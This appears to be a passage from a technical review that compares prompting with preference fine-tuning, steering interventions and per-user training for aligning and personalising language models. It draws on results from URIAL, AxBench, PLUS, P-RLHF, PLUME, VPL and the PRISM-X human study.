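| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
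| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first replies, Llama 2 shows the same reversal as before. In Llama 3, the instruct model leads by 1.45 points at 8B and 1.25 at 70B. The prompted score at 70B hardly changed between the two generations (7.61 and 7.71), while the instruct score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Meta seems to have got better at training, and prompting seems to have matched Llama 2's training partly because that training was weak. A comparison with a developer's own instruct model therefore depends on the developer's skill and budget as much as on the method.

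The prompt did worst on follow-up questions. URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges, and Zhao and colleagues found that this was much of the problem. When they added three two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, a little over half the way to the instruct model's 7.73.

They also found that URIAL contributes less than it seems to. Lin and colleagues had set their models to pick the most probable token every time and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on first replies. URIAL raised this to 6.95, a gain of 0.70, compared with a gain of 2.02 for the instruct model. A good deal of a prompted model's score may therefore come from decoding settings rather than the prompt.

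Adding more examples raised scores on first replies, but the scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, even though Llama 3.1 8B had room for more than 200. Choosing the examples carefully helped more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates, kept the one that raised the MT-Bench score most, and repeated the search twice. With the resulting three examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the instruct model. Because they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, some of that gain is probably specific to that test. On AlpacaEval 2, the same prompt raised the length-controlled win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

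None of this shows that training makes better use of a given set of examples than prompting does. To test that, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples either in the prompt or for supervised fine-tuning. On first replies, the two methods did equally well with Mistral 7B up to 50 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On second replies, fine-tuning did better throughout. Second replies got worse as more single-exchange examples were added to the prompt, but improved with training on the same examples. Perhaps a model copies the pattern of examples in its prompt but learns something more general when trained on them. The examples were demonstrations rather than preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO or RLHF would compare with prompting on equal data.

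### Knowledge, tools and dialogue

Average scores don't show the large differences between tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, compared URIAL with Meta's chat models at all three sizes of Llama 2. The knowledge test consists of factual questions, the tool test covers the steps of using outside software, the dialogue test is MT-Bench, and the last test, IFEval, contains instructions a program can check, such as a minimum length.

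| Test | 7B URIAL | 7B chat | 13B URIAL | 13B chat | 70B URIAL | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (%) | 27.5 | 18.6 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Tools (%) | 28.0 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Dialogue (out of 10) | 3.35 | 5.71 | 3.74 | 5.88 | 5.34 | 6.31 |
| Instructions (%) | 20.6 | 41.5 | 25.0 | 44.3 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

At 70B, the prompted model scores higher than the preference fine-tuned model on knowledge and tool use, but lower on dialogue and instruction following. With a different prompt that included example answers from GPT-4, its lead on tool use grew to 57.9% against 41.3%, but it still scored lower on dialogue, 5.68 against 6.31.

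On knowledge, prompting did better than preference fine-tuning only because it lowered scores less. With no prompt, the pretrained models scored 30.7%, 36.3% and 42.2%, higher than with either method at every size. The test counts an answer as right only if it appears in the first sentence, so a model that knows the answer could still fail by opening with a pleasantry.

URIAL also lowered instruction-following scores by 5.9 points at 7B and 5.0 at 13B, and left the 70B score about the same. Its examples demonstrate one style of answer, and a small model may stick to that style when the user has asked for something else. The chat models' lead shrinks with model size, from 20.9 points to 14.4 on instruction following and from 2.36 to 0.97 on dialogue. That fits the prediction that prompting catches up as models get better at using a prompt, though the 14-point gap on instruction following is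 still large.

The two studies disagree about the size of the gap. For Llama 2 70B on MT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues report averages of 7.11 for URIAL and 7.20 for the chat model, while Huang and colleagues report 5.34 and 6.31. Both studies nominally used the same prompt and models. The disagreement could come from different judges or text-generation settings. If so, choices unrelated to prompting or training can produce a gap of 1 point on this test.

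### Working a concept into an answer

Instruct models are a more realistic starting point, and AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares methods on them at several sizes. In AxBench, the model has to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". A model judge scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three things: how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5, and an excellent answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. An untreated model would rarely mention apple trees, so its score should be close to 0, and a method's score is roughly its improvement over the untreated model.

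*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses AxBench to compare prompting with RePS, a preference-training method, on Google's Gemma models from 2B to 27B. For each concept, RePS trained on 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but only the chosen one included the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers that included the concept, so the preferences didn't come from people. For prompting, a language model wrote a system prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples.

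RePS trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of addition. The simplest is a steering vector, which they add to the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) at one layer. The second is LoRA. The third is LoReFT, which trains small matrices that edit the activations for the prompt's tokens. All three change the model much less than the full preference fine-tuning that produced the chat models above.

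The objective builds on SimPO, so it has no reference model. Write $p_s$ for the probabilities of the model with the addition and $p_0$ for those of the original. Training raises

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p_s(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log p_s(y_l \mid x),$$

$$\beta = \max\big(\log p_0(y_l \mid x) - \log p_0(y_w \mid x),\ 1\big),$$

by minimising $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Suppose the original model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −60 and the one about apple trees −100. Then $\beta$ is 40, and if the answers are equally long, making the apple-tree answer more likely counts forty times as much as making the ordinary one less likely. A second term in the loss trains the model to return to the ordinary answer when the addition works in reverse.

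How well preference training worked depended heavily on the loss. With a steering vector at 2B, RePS scored 0.756, while BiPO, an earlier method that compares the model with a reference as DPO does, scored 0.199. A test of BiPO alone would have suggested that preference training hardly works for this task. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO keeps the model too close to its original behavior, in which answers about programming almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

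The table gives the RePS scores next to the prompt's. The last column is the best of the three trained versions minus the prompt.

| Model and concept set | Prompt | Steering vector | LoRA | LoReFT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, first set | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 | +0.100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, second set | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 | +0.074 |
| Gemma 2 9B, first set | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 | −0.183 |
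| Gemma 2 9B, second set | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 | −0.313 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 100 concepts | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 | −0.256 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 100 concepts | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 | −0.278 |

Preference training scores higher than prompting at 2B but lower at every larger size. The six rows can't be read as a single trend, though, because between 9B and 12B the model family changes from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the concept set shrinks from 500 to 100, and the limit on answer length rises from 128 tokens to 768. A longer answer gives a model more room to include the concept naturally, so part of the jump in scores between those rows probably isn't due to size.

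The 2B and 9B models share a family and an answer length, although each row has its own list of concepts. From 2B to 9B, the prompt's score rises by about 0.35, while the best trained score either rises by about 0.1 or falls slightly. The 12B and 27B models share a family, a length limit and all 100 concepts, and the gap hardly changes from 12B (−0.256) to 27B (−0.278). So almost all the evidence for an effect of size comes from the step from 2B to 9B.

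Poorly chosen training settings may explain some of the prompt's lead. LoRA was the best or nearly the best method at 2B but fell far behind the steering vector on the Gemma 3 models, where LoReFT nearly failed. There is no obvious reason for LoRA to work less well on larger models. Wu and colleagues tried 168 combinations of settings for each method on the Gemma 3 models, up from 72 on Gemma 2, and still think a wider search might have found better ones.

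They also tested the opposite task, keeping a concept out of the answer. Prompting beat their steering vectors on this task at every model size, including 2B, where it scored 1.397 against 1.205 on the first concept set. Written instructions were easier to override in the larger models.

AxBench's bigger limitation is that it tests whether a model inserts a concept into its answers, which is not the same as satisfying a person. A model that always mentioned apple trees, even in an answer about tax returns, could be very annoying to use. The task also suits prompting unusually well, because a few words state the goal completely. AxBench therefore can't test whether training picks up preferences that people can't put into words. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which people judged both methods, is much closer to the question.

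### Methods from 2026

Better training has since changed the ranking of the methods at some model sizes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, noted that a steering vector usually acts on every token, including those the model is generating, and that this can make the answer worse. Their version, PrOSV, acts on only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the user's request. Its strength is learned during training, whereas earlier methods needed a separate search for the right strength for each concept.

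With a preference objective, PrOSV scored 0.803 at 2B, where the prompt scored 0.698. At 9B it scored higher than RePS but still lower than the prompt, 0.905 to 1.075. On Qwen2.5 32B, it scored slightly higher than the prompt, 1.102 to 1.060. Bao and colleagues conclude that prompting stops improving at about 9B while steering vectors benefit from larger models. Two model families are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the prompt's scores of about 1.5 on Gemma 3 are evidence against it. But the 32B result does show that prompting doesn't always lead above 9B.

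PrOSV's win at 32B also didn't carry over to longer inputs. When Bao and colleagues applied the same concepts to mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the written prompt scored 1.47 and PrOSV scored 1.08.

| Model | No steering | Prompt | PrOSV | Vector on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 50.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 66.8% | 4.2% |
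| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 79.2% | 6.9% |

A vector that acted on every token scored 0.982 on AxBench at 32B, not far behind the prompt, but left the model almost unable to do school mathematics. AxBench's three scores don't detect this damage because its requests are mostly open-ended. The prompt did the least harm at every size, and the loss it caused fell from 18 points at 2B to under 4 at 32B. A larger model seems able to mention a prompted concept, such as apple trees, and still solve the problem.

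PSR, the method with the best AxBench scores at 2B and 9B, is a small module that imitates the effect of a steering prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) fed a model the same answer with and without the prompt and recorded how the prompt changed the model's activations at each token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, which a constant steering vector can't reproduce. PSR was then trained to reproduce those changes without the prompt. This is similar to context distillation, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

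PSR scored 0.871 at 2B and 1.120 at 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for the prompt. PSR imitates prompting, but it can beat the prompt because its training answers came from a stronger model. The improvement came from including the concept more fully, and at 2B the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. HyperSteer, a 2025 method that uses a second network to turn a written instruction into an intervention, also scored slightly higher than the prompt at both sizes, with 0.742 and 1.091. PSR's results show that a trained intervention can beat a prompt at 9B, but PSR doesn't train on preferences, so they leave open whether training on preference data could do the same.

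Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how often two Gemma 2 models followed formatting instructions from IFEval. This test is more informative about size because both models came from the same family and were given the same instructions.

| Model | No instruction | Prompt | Best trained intervention | Prompt with a trained intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 66.8% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
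| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

From 2B to 9B, the prompt's gain grows from 56 points to 74, while the trained intervention's grows only from 58 to 61, so the prompt goes from slightly behind to well ahead, as it did on AxBench. Part of the prompt's advantage comes from instructions that contain a number, such as how many sections to write, because a single trained intervention learns only "write sections", while a prompt can state any number. When Heyman and Vandeputte left those instructions out, the best version of PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models.

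The last column combines the prompt with a single-layer version of PSR and has the highest scores at both sizes. Adding the trained intervention to the prompt gained another 16 points at 2B and 7 at 9B. It cut errors by about half at each size, so the gain at 9B is smaller mostly because the prompt alone left fewer errors to fix. The combined answers were somewhat less coherent than those from the prompt alone at 2B, but hardly differed in coherence at 9B.

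## How can a model be fitted to one person?

A developer can describe a person in the prompt, train parameters for that person, or do both. Most published comparisons favour trained parameters, but they mostly used open-weight models of 14B or smaller and usually judged the outputs with a model or an automatic score. In the comparison where training had the clearest advantage, the preference was a single sentence, so prompting probably did worse because a weak model followed the prompt poorly.

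### Little data, and people who disagree

Each person provides very little training data. PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues trained on, is large for this field, yet its 1,500 participants averaged only about five conversations and 46 ratings each. By comparison, Gao and colleagues used most of 100,000 labelled pairs to train a single reward model.

Pooling everyone's choices makes up for having few from each person, but the resulting model is less accurate for people with unusual tastes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that the pooled estimate is further from the truth for a minority than for the majority. Suppose 70% of people always choose the longer of two summaries and 30% always choose the shorter. A pooled model learns that a person picks the longer one with probability 0.7. That is off by 0.3 for the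 majority and by 0.7 for the minority, and the minority's error grows as the minority shrinks.

### Describing the person in the prompt

Kirk and colleagues tested two profile prompts. One gives demographic details such as age, gender and employment, from which the model has to guess what the person wants. The other is a summary by GPT-4o that also draws on the person's own account of what they want from AI.

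A summary of a person's history leaves things out before the next request is known. Retrieval instead searches the history at each request and adds only a few items to the prompt. The simplest search picks items that resemble the request, but these may not be the most helpful ones. In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) instead trained the search program on results, for example by rewarding it for choosing documents that led to better personalised text. This significantly improved results on six of seven datasets.

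Commercial assistants apply the same idea to past conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions products and research prototypes that build a personal memory store. If the store holds text, the developer can let the user read it and delete entries, which then no longer reach the prompt.

### Learning what to write in the prompt

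PLUS learns from people's choices what a profile should contain. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train two models together. A summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a short text $z$. A reward model reads $z$ and predicts which of two answers the user will choose, by minimising

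$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w \mid z) - r(x, y_l \mid z)\big).$$

Reinforcement learning then rewards the summariser when this loss is low, so it learns to write whatever makes the user's choices easier to predict. In one test, half the simulated users liked to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user preferred short, factual information, while a trained one wrote that the user wanted to know about cats.

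In a harder test, each simulated user valued either helpfulness or honesty. A 3B reward model predicted 58.8% of choices with no information about the user, 59.3% with summaries by GPT-4o, and 69.9% with summaries by a trained 3B model. When Nam and colleagues told the reward model what the user valued, it predicted 69.0%. The trained model's summaries had therefore captured about all the useful information on what the user valued, while GPT-4o, a far more capable model, had missed nearly all of it.

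Real people were much harder to predict. On PRISM, the reward model reached 62.9% with PLUS and 59.8% without any information about the user. All the personalised reward models did poorly on people who weren't in the training data.

PLUS summaries also work as ordinary profile prompts. Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summaries of 308 new PRISM users and compared its answers with its default answers. The personalised answers won 72% of the time, and 69% with GPT-4.1. The judge was a reward model trained to use what participants had said in a survey that they valued, and the participants never saw the answers. The summaries also improved GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting people's choices by 19.5%, but GPT-4.1's by only 2.9%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise found that how much a user profile helped a reward model depended on the base model, and that size mattered less than how readily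 the model adapted.

PPOpt instead rewrites the user's request. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to infer a profile from the conversation history and reword the new request to suit it. In the synthetic training conversations, one model played a user with a hidden persona, a second played the assistant, and a third added noise such as spelling mistakes. A prompt counted as a success if the simulated user asked for no follow-up. Real users also give up after bad answers and ask for more after good ones, so this label would often be wrong for them.

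### A soft prompt for each user

P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues, represents each user by a soft prompt learned from their choices. In the version that Kirk and colleagues used, the soft prompt is a weighted mix of components that all users share:

$$e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} V_k.$$

Here $V_k$ is one of $K$ shared components, each ten tokens long, and $w_{ik}$ is user $i$'s weight on it. In a model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, a separate soft prompt for each user would need 40,960 numbers. With $K = 10$, the mix needs only ten per user, plus 409,600 that everyone shares. Forty-six ratings can constrain ten numbers much better than 40,960, and each user's ratings also help fit the soft prompts of people with similar tastes.

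Training uses a version of the DPO loss. For user $u$, define the margin between the chosen and rejected answers as

$$m_u = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x, u)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x, u)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

and let $m_0$ be the same margin with a generic soft prompt $e_0$ in place of the user's own. The loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \sigma(m_u) - (1 - \alpha) \log \sigma(m_0).$$

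Suppose a user likes short answers and most others like long ones. On one of this user's pairs, the margin might be 1 with their own soft prompt and −0.5 with the generic one. The two loss terms are then 0.31 and 0.97, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is 0.64. The generic term will stay high on this pair because most other users' choices train the generic soft prompt to favor long answers. Training can still lower the first term by changing the user's own weights.

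A new user receives the generic soft prompt, which gives roughly the same result as pooled preference fine-tuning. The user can also supply a written description for the model to use. To personalize the model further, the developer has to collect some of the user's choices and fit the user's weights to them.

Li and colleagues compared P-RLHF with prompting on six simulated users, each defined by one instruction, such as to give answers that an elementary school student could understand. They trained Tulu 7B, a 2023 instruct model, on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had labelled according to these instructions. The P-RLHF model never received the instructions, yet GPT-4 chose its answers over those of the same model with the exact instruction in its prompt 70% of the time. The rate ranged from 48% to 90% across users.

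The instruction in the prompt stated each user's entire preference, and the judge used the same instruction, so training's advantage didn't come from information the prompt lacked. Prompting seems to have lost because a 7B model from 2023 didn't follow the instruction very fully, and a model that follows instructions better might close the gap.

Learning from choices can also take a preference too far. In another experiment, three of ten simulated users always chose the shorter summary. After training, the model gave those three users empty summaries, although no summary in the training data was empty. A user who had instead prompted the model to "keep it short" would have got a summary. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as correct, since the data imply that shorter is always better.

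They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on PRISM and had GPT-4o play the participants. P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of comparisons with a pooled DPO model that had the same written information about each person. However, there were only 76 comparisons, and because a tie counted as a win for both sides, a rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that P-RLHF was better. Kirk and colleagues asked real participants, who rated P-RLHF only slightly above pooled training.

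### An adapter for each user

A more resource-intensive approach gives each person their own LoRA matrices. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, OPPU, which first trains one adapter on everyone's writing and then a second for each user on that user's writing. With little writing per user, the second adapter easily overfits, memorising the examples instead of learning the person's style. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also warns of overfitting when fine-tuning on sparse personal data.

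PLUME leaves less for each user to learn. Leaving out scaling constants, a weight matrix becomes

$$W_u = W_0 + B C_u A + b_u a_u.$$

The shared matrices $A$ and $B$ are trained on data from all users. $A$ reduces the model's activations to a few directions that matter for the task, the square matrix $C_u$ recombines those directions for user $u$, and $B$ expands the result. The last term is a low-rank adapter that captures what the shared directions miss. With rank 4 in that term, PLUME did about as well as OPPU with rank 64. A smaller version, PLUME-s, also shares most of the personal adapter across layers.

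The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for Mistral 7B on five writing tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the person wrote, and the scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieved history in the prompt | One adapter for everyone | PLUME-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 35.0 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 41.2 |
| Product reviews | 34.0 | 33.9 | 38.8 | 43.7 |
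| Posts on a topic | 28.9 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| News headlines | 13.1 | 14.7 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| Paper titles | 39.1 | 39.8 | 46.5 | 51.8 |

Retrieval added less than 2 points on every task, while PLUME-s added between 3 and 13. But much of PLUME-s's gain doesn't depend on personalization. On headlines, a single adapter shared by everyone achieved nearly four-fifths of it, presumably because the model learned what a headline looks like. A prompt describing the format might also have produced some of this gain. Abstracts provide the strongest case for personal parameters, because the shared adapter added nothing there.

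### Merging models

Personalised Soups trains no parameters for the individual at all. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, chose three dimensions on which people differ (expertise, amount of detail and friendliness) and trained a separate copy of Tulu 7B for each end of each one. A user who wants simple, detailed and friendly answers gets a weighted average of the parameters of the three matching models:

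$$\theta_u = \sum_n w_n \theta_n, \qquad \sum_n w_n = 1.$$

With ten such dimensions, a developer would train 20 models to cover 1,024 combinations. But users can only choose from preferences that someone has already thought of.

GPT-4 and crowdworkers compared a merged model with one given the same preferences in a prompt. The merged model won 55.0% of decided comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 62.5% when crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers judged by preferences the researchers had assigned rather than their own.

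Jang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model with the preference instructions in its prompt. Crowdworkers chose this model over the merged one 56.2% of the time, and over the untrained model with the same instructions 56.3% of the time. Training a model to follow profile prompts may therefore work at least as well as building each profile into the weights.

### Reward models that infer the user

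Variational preference learning (VPL) puts the personal part in the reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads a few of a person's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over a hidden vector $z$. The reward model then scores answers using $z$. Training maximises

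$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{pairs})\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term favours vectors that predict the person's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from $p(z)$, the distribution assumed for a person with no data. A new user needs to label only a few pairs, and the system needs no further training or demographic details. Because $q$ also measures uncertainty, the system can select the most informative pairs to ask about.

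The penalty can also prevent personalization. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when data are sparse and the reward model is very flexible, VPL can ignore $z$ and revert to one reward model for everyone. Giving every user the same distribution brings the penalty to zero, and it reduces accuracy only slightly if a few pairs reveal little about a person. To address this, Kim and Kim create an imaginary opposite for each user, who makes the reverse choices, and use the contrast to guide the encoder.

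A simpler design assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so that only the weights differ between people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimates a new user's weights from ten responses. Human judges preferred its method to default GPT-4o in 67% of comparisons. GPT-4o was not given a profile of the user, so this is evidence for personalisation but doesn't show that learned weights work better than a description of the user in the prompt.

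### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing changes a single association in the weights. For a user with a peanut allergy, the edit links "restaurants" to "peanut-free". *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to do this. One of them, ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix, worked on direct questions such as "What's my hobby?" but failed on indirect ones such as what to do at the weekend. Adding a cluster of related terms to the edit, such as "dog", "puppy" and "canine", helped with indirect questions, and most of the benefit came from the first three terms.

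The edits also lasted when unrelated conversation came before the question. By the eighth exchange, models with the preference in the prompt acknowledged it less than 20% of the time, while edited models still did so at a high rate, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. But the prompt stated the preference only once, at the start, and a deployed system could repeat it before each answer. Huang and colleagues also left out retrieval. All their models were 7B or 8B, so the study can't show whether larger models forget less.

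### Data, new users, deletion and closed models

| Method | Data it needs | What a new user gets | Seeing and deleting what it holds | Works on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile prompt | A survey, or past choices to summarise | A profile as soon as they describe themselves | The user can read, edit or delete the text | Yes |
| Retrieval or memory | Past documents or conversations | Nothing personal until a history builds up | The user can read or delete entries if the developer allows it | Yes |
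| PLUS | Many people's choices for training, then the user's conversations | A summary of their first conversations | The user can read and edit the summary | Yes |
| PPOpt | Simulated conversations for training, then the user's history | Rewritten requests once there is some history | The inferred profile is text | Yes |
| P-RLHF | The user's choices between answers | The generic soft prompt | Unreadable numbers that the developer can delete | No |
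| Per-user LoRA, PLUME | The user's own writing | The shared adapter | Unreadable numbers that the developer can delete | No |
| Personalised Soups | Labelled pairs for each preset preference | A merged model once they pick from the menu | The user's selections form a short, readable list | No |
| VPL | Many people's choices, then a few of the user's | A vector inferred from a few choices | Unreadable, but the developer can delete choices and recompute it | Only to pick among its answers |
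| Editing | One stated fact per edit | An edit for each fact they state | The developer can keep a list of edits and undo them | No |

Deletion is less complete than it may appear from the table. In P-RLHF, each person's choices also affect the shared components and the model's own weights, so deleting the person's soft prompt does not remove all of their influence. PLUS has a milder form of this problem because its summariser learned from other people's conversations. Nam and colleagues advise removing sensitive information before training.

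Prompt-based methods have the advantage on nearly every practical point here. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) still argues for using both prompts and training, with prompts for immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. Its reasons are that long histories don't fit in a prompt without losing detail, and that prompts change surface behavior more easily than they change how a model reasons.

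### Personalisation at more than one size

Few studies compare the two approaches on the same personal data at several sizes. *YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) is the broadest. Ding and Ito had 100 people chat with game characters for five days in English, Chinese or Japanese, then tested whether models could use the first four days to write each person's replies on the fifth.

The table gives overall scores, in standard deviations above or below the average for all the methods and models tested. The profile prompt briefly describes the user, and the prompt in the next column adds examples of the user's replies. The prompt in the reasoning column asks the model to reason before it replies.

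| Model | Profile prompt | Examples in the prompt | Reasoning prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.76 | −0.46 or lower | not run | 0.22 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.66 | −0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.45 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.72 | not run |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.10 | not run |

Supervised fine-tuning beats examples in the prompt by at least 0.68 on the 8B model and ties with them on the 14B one. Prompting may catch up with fine-tuning as models get larger, but these two models also come from different developers. A second 8B model, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 3, scored 0.49 with examples and 0.89 with fine-tuning, so the gap varies a lot even at one size. The gap is also wide on GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published.

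DPO scored far below supervised fine-tuning on both models. It beat the profile prompt by 0.30 at 8B and matched it at 14B. Its training pairs contrasted personalised replies with generic ones, which may teach a model to avoid generic wording without teaching it how a particular person writes.

No person judged these replies. The six measures cover features such as shared wording, similar length and variety of vocabulary, and Ding and Ito acknowledge that the scores may not match human judgment. The task is also to write as the user would, whereas an assistant usually writes for the user, who may not want replies in their own style.

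The PLUS experiments are smaller but keep to one model family. They compare giving a reward model a written summary of the user (PLUS) with giving it a learned vector representing the user (VPL). The summary did better in every comparison, but model size had no consistent effect on its lead. On a test with two types of simulated user, the lead was 11.0 points with a 0.5B reward model and 12.7 with a 3B one. On a test where users valued different combinations of four qualities, it fell from 7.9 points with the smaller model to 4.4 with the larger.

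## What did people prefer when they tried both?

In a blind test, 530 people talked to both kinds of model and preferred the one fine-tuned on preferences to the one given a profile prompt. They even liked the prompted model less than the control. Training on each person's own choices added very little to training on everyone's choices together. However, the fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and most of the prompt's disadvantage seems to come from versions that ran on a larger model. The experiment is good evidence about one 8B model and some simple prompts, but it can't show how either method's gain changes with model size.

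### Inviting the PRISM participants back

In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models for the PRISM dataset. They rated the answers, and each wrote a short description of how an AI should behave. Kirk and colleagues invited them back in September 2025 for PRISM-X, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. About 42% of these came from the UK or the US and 60% had a university degree, so they were not a cross-section of the world.

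Each participant compared four models:

- The control was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a basic system prompt.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO on the PRISM participants' choices.
- The personalised model had the same training plus a soft prompt for each user, using P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues.
- The prompted model was an untrained Llama, at either 8B or 70B, with a profile prompt. The profile held either demographic details alone or a fuller summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's 2023 data.

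Every system prompt, with or without a profile, asked for answers of around 50 words. Both training runs used LoRA, made one pass through the data and had the same settings. Meta had already trained the control on preferences.

Participants did the task four times, once with no set topic and once each about their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then had two minutes to chat with all four side by side. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and bid for a weekly subscription to each.

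Over two years, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%, but their wishes changed much less. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still described what they wanted. Nearly half made edits when offered the chance, but the edits were mostly small. The profiles were therefore probably not badly out of date.

### Choices, ratings and bids

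Every measure put the four models in the same order. In the table, the last three columns compare each model with the control.

| Model | Favourite first answer | Odds of ranking first | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Control | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Profile prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

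These differences are real but moderate. In head-to-head comparisons taken from the rankings, the personalised model beat the control 59% of the time and the pooled model beat it 58%. The prompted model beat the control only 43% of the time and lost to the two trained models in about 65% of comparisons. Even so, many people preferred this weakest model in many conversations.

The trained models' lead didn't vary significantly with the topic. It held for emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered, so the training seems to have taught something more general than how to discuss PRISM's topics.

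The average bid was about $3 a week, so a premium of $0.43 is around 15%. Kirk and colleagues told participants that they would select one model at random and sell it at a fixed cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. Bids didn't affect the price, so participants had no reason to bid anything except what the subscription was worth to them. They learned afterwards that no subscriptions were available. Not everyone understood the rule, and those who correctly answered the test questions about cost bid less. Adjusting for this didn't change the differences between models.

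People's actions in the conversations were a weaker guide to their preferences. They were slightly more likely to send their second message to the personalised model first, and they wrote about 13 more characters per conversation to it than to the control. Neither the pooled nor the prompted model differed from the control on these measures. The model that ranked first on these measures matched the one people said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time.

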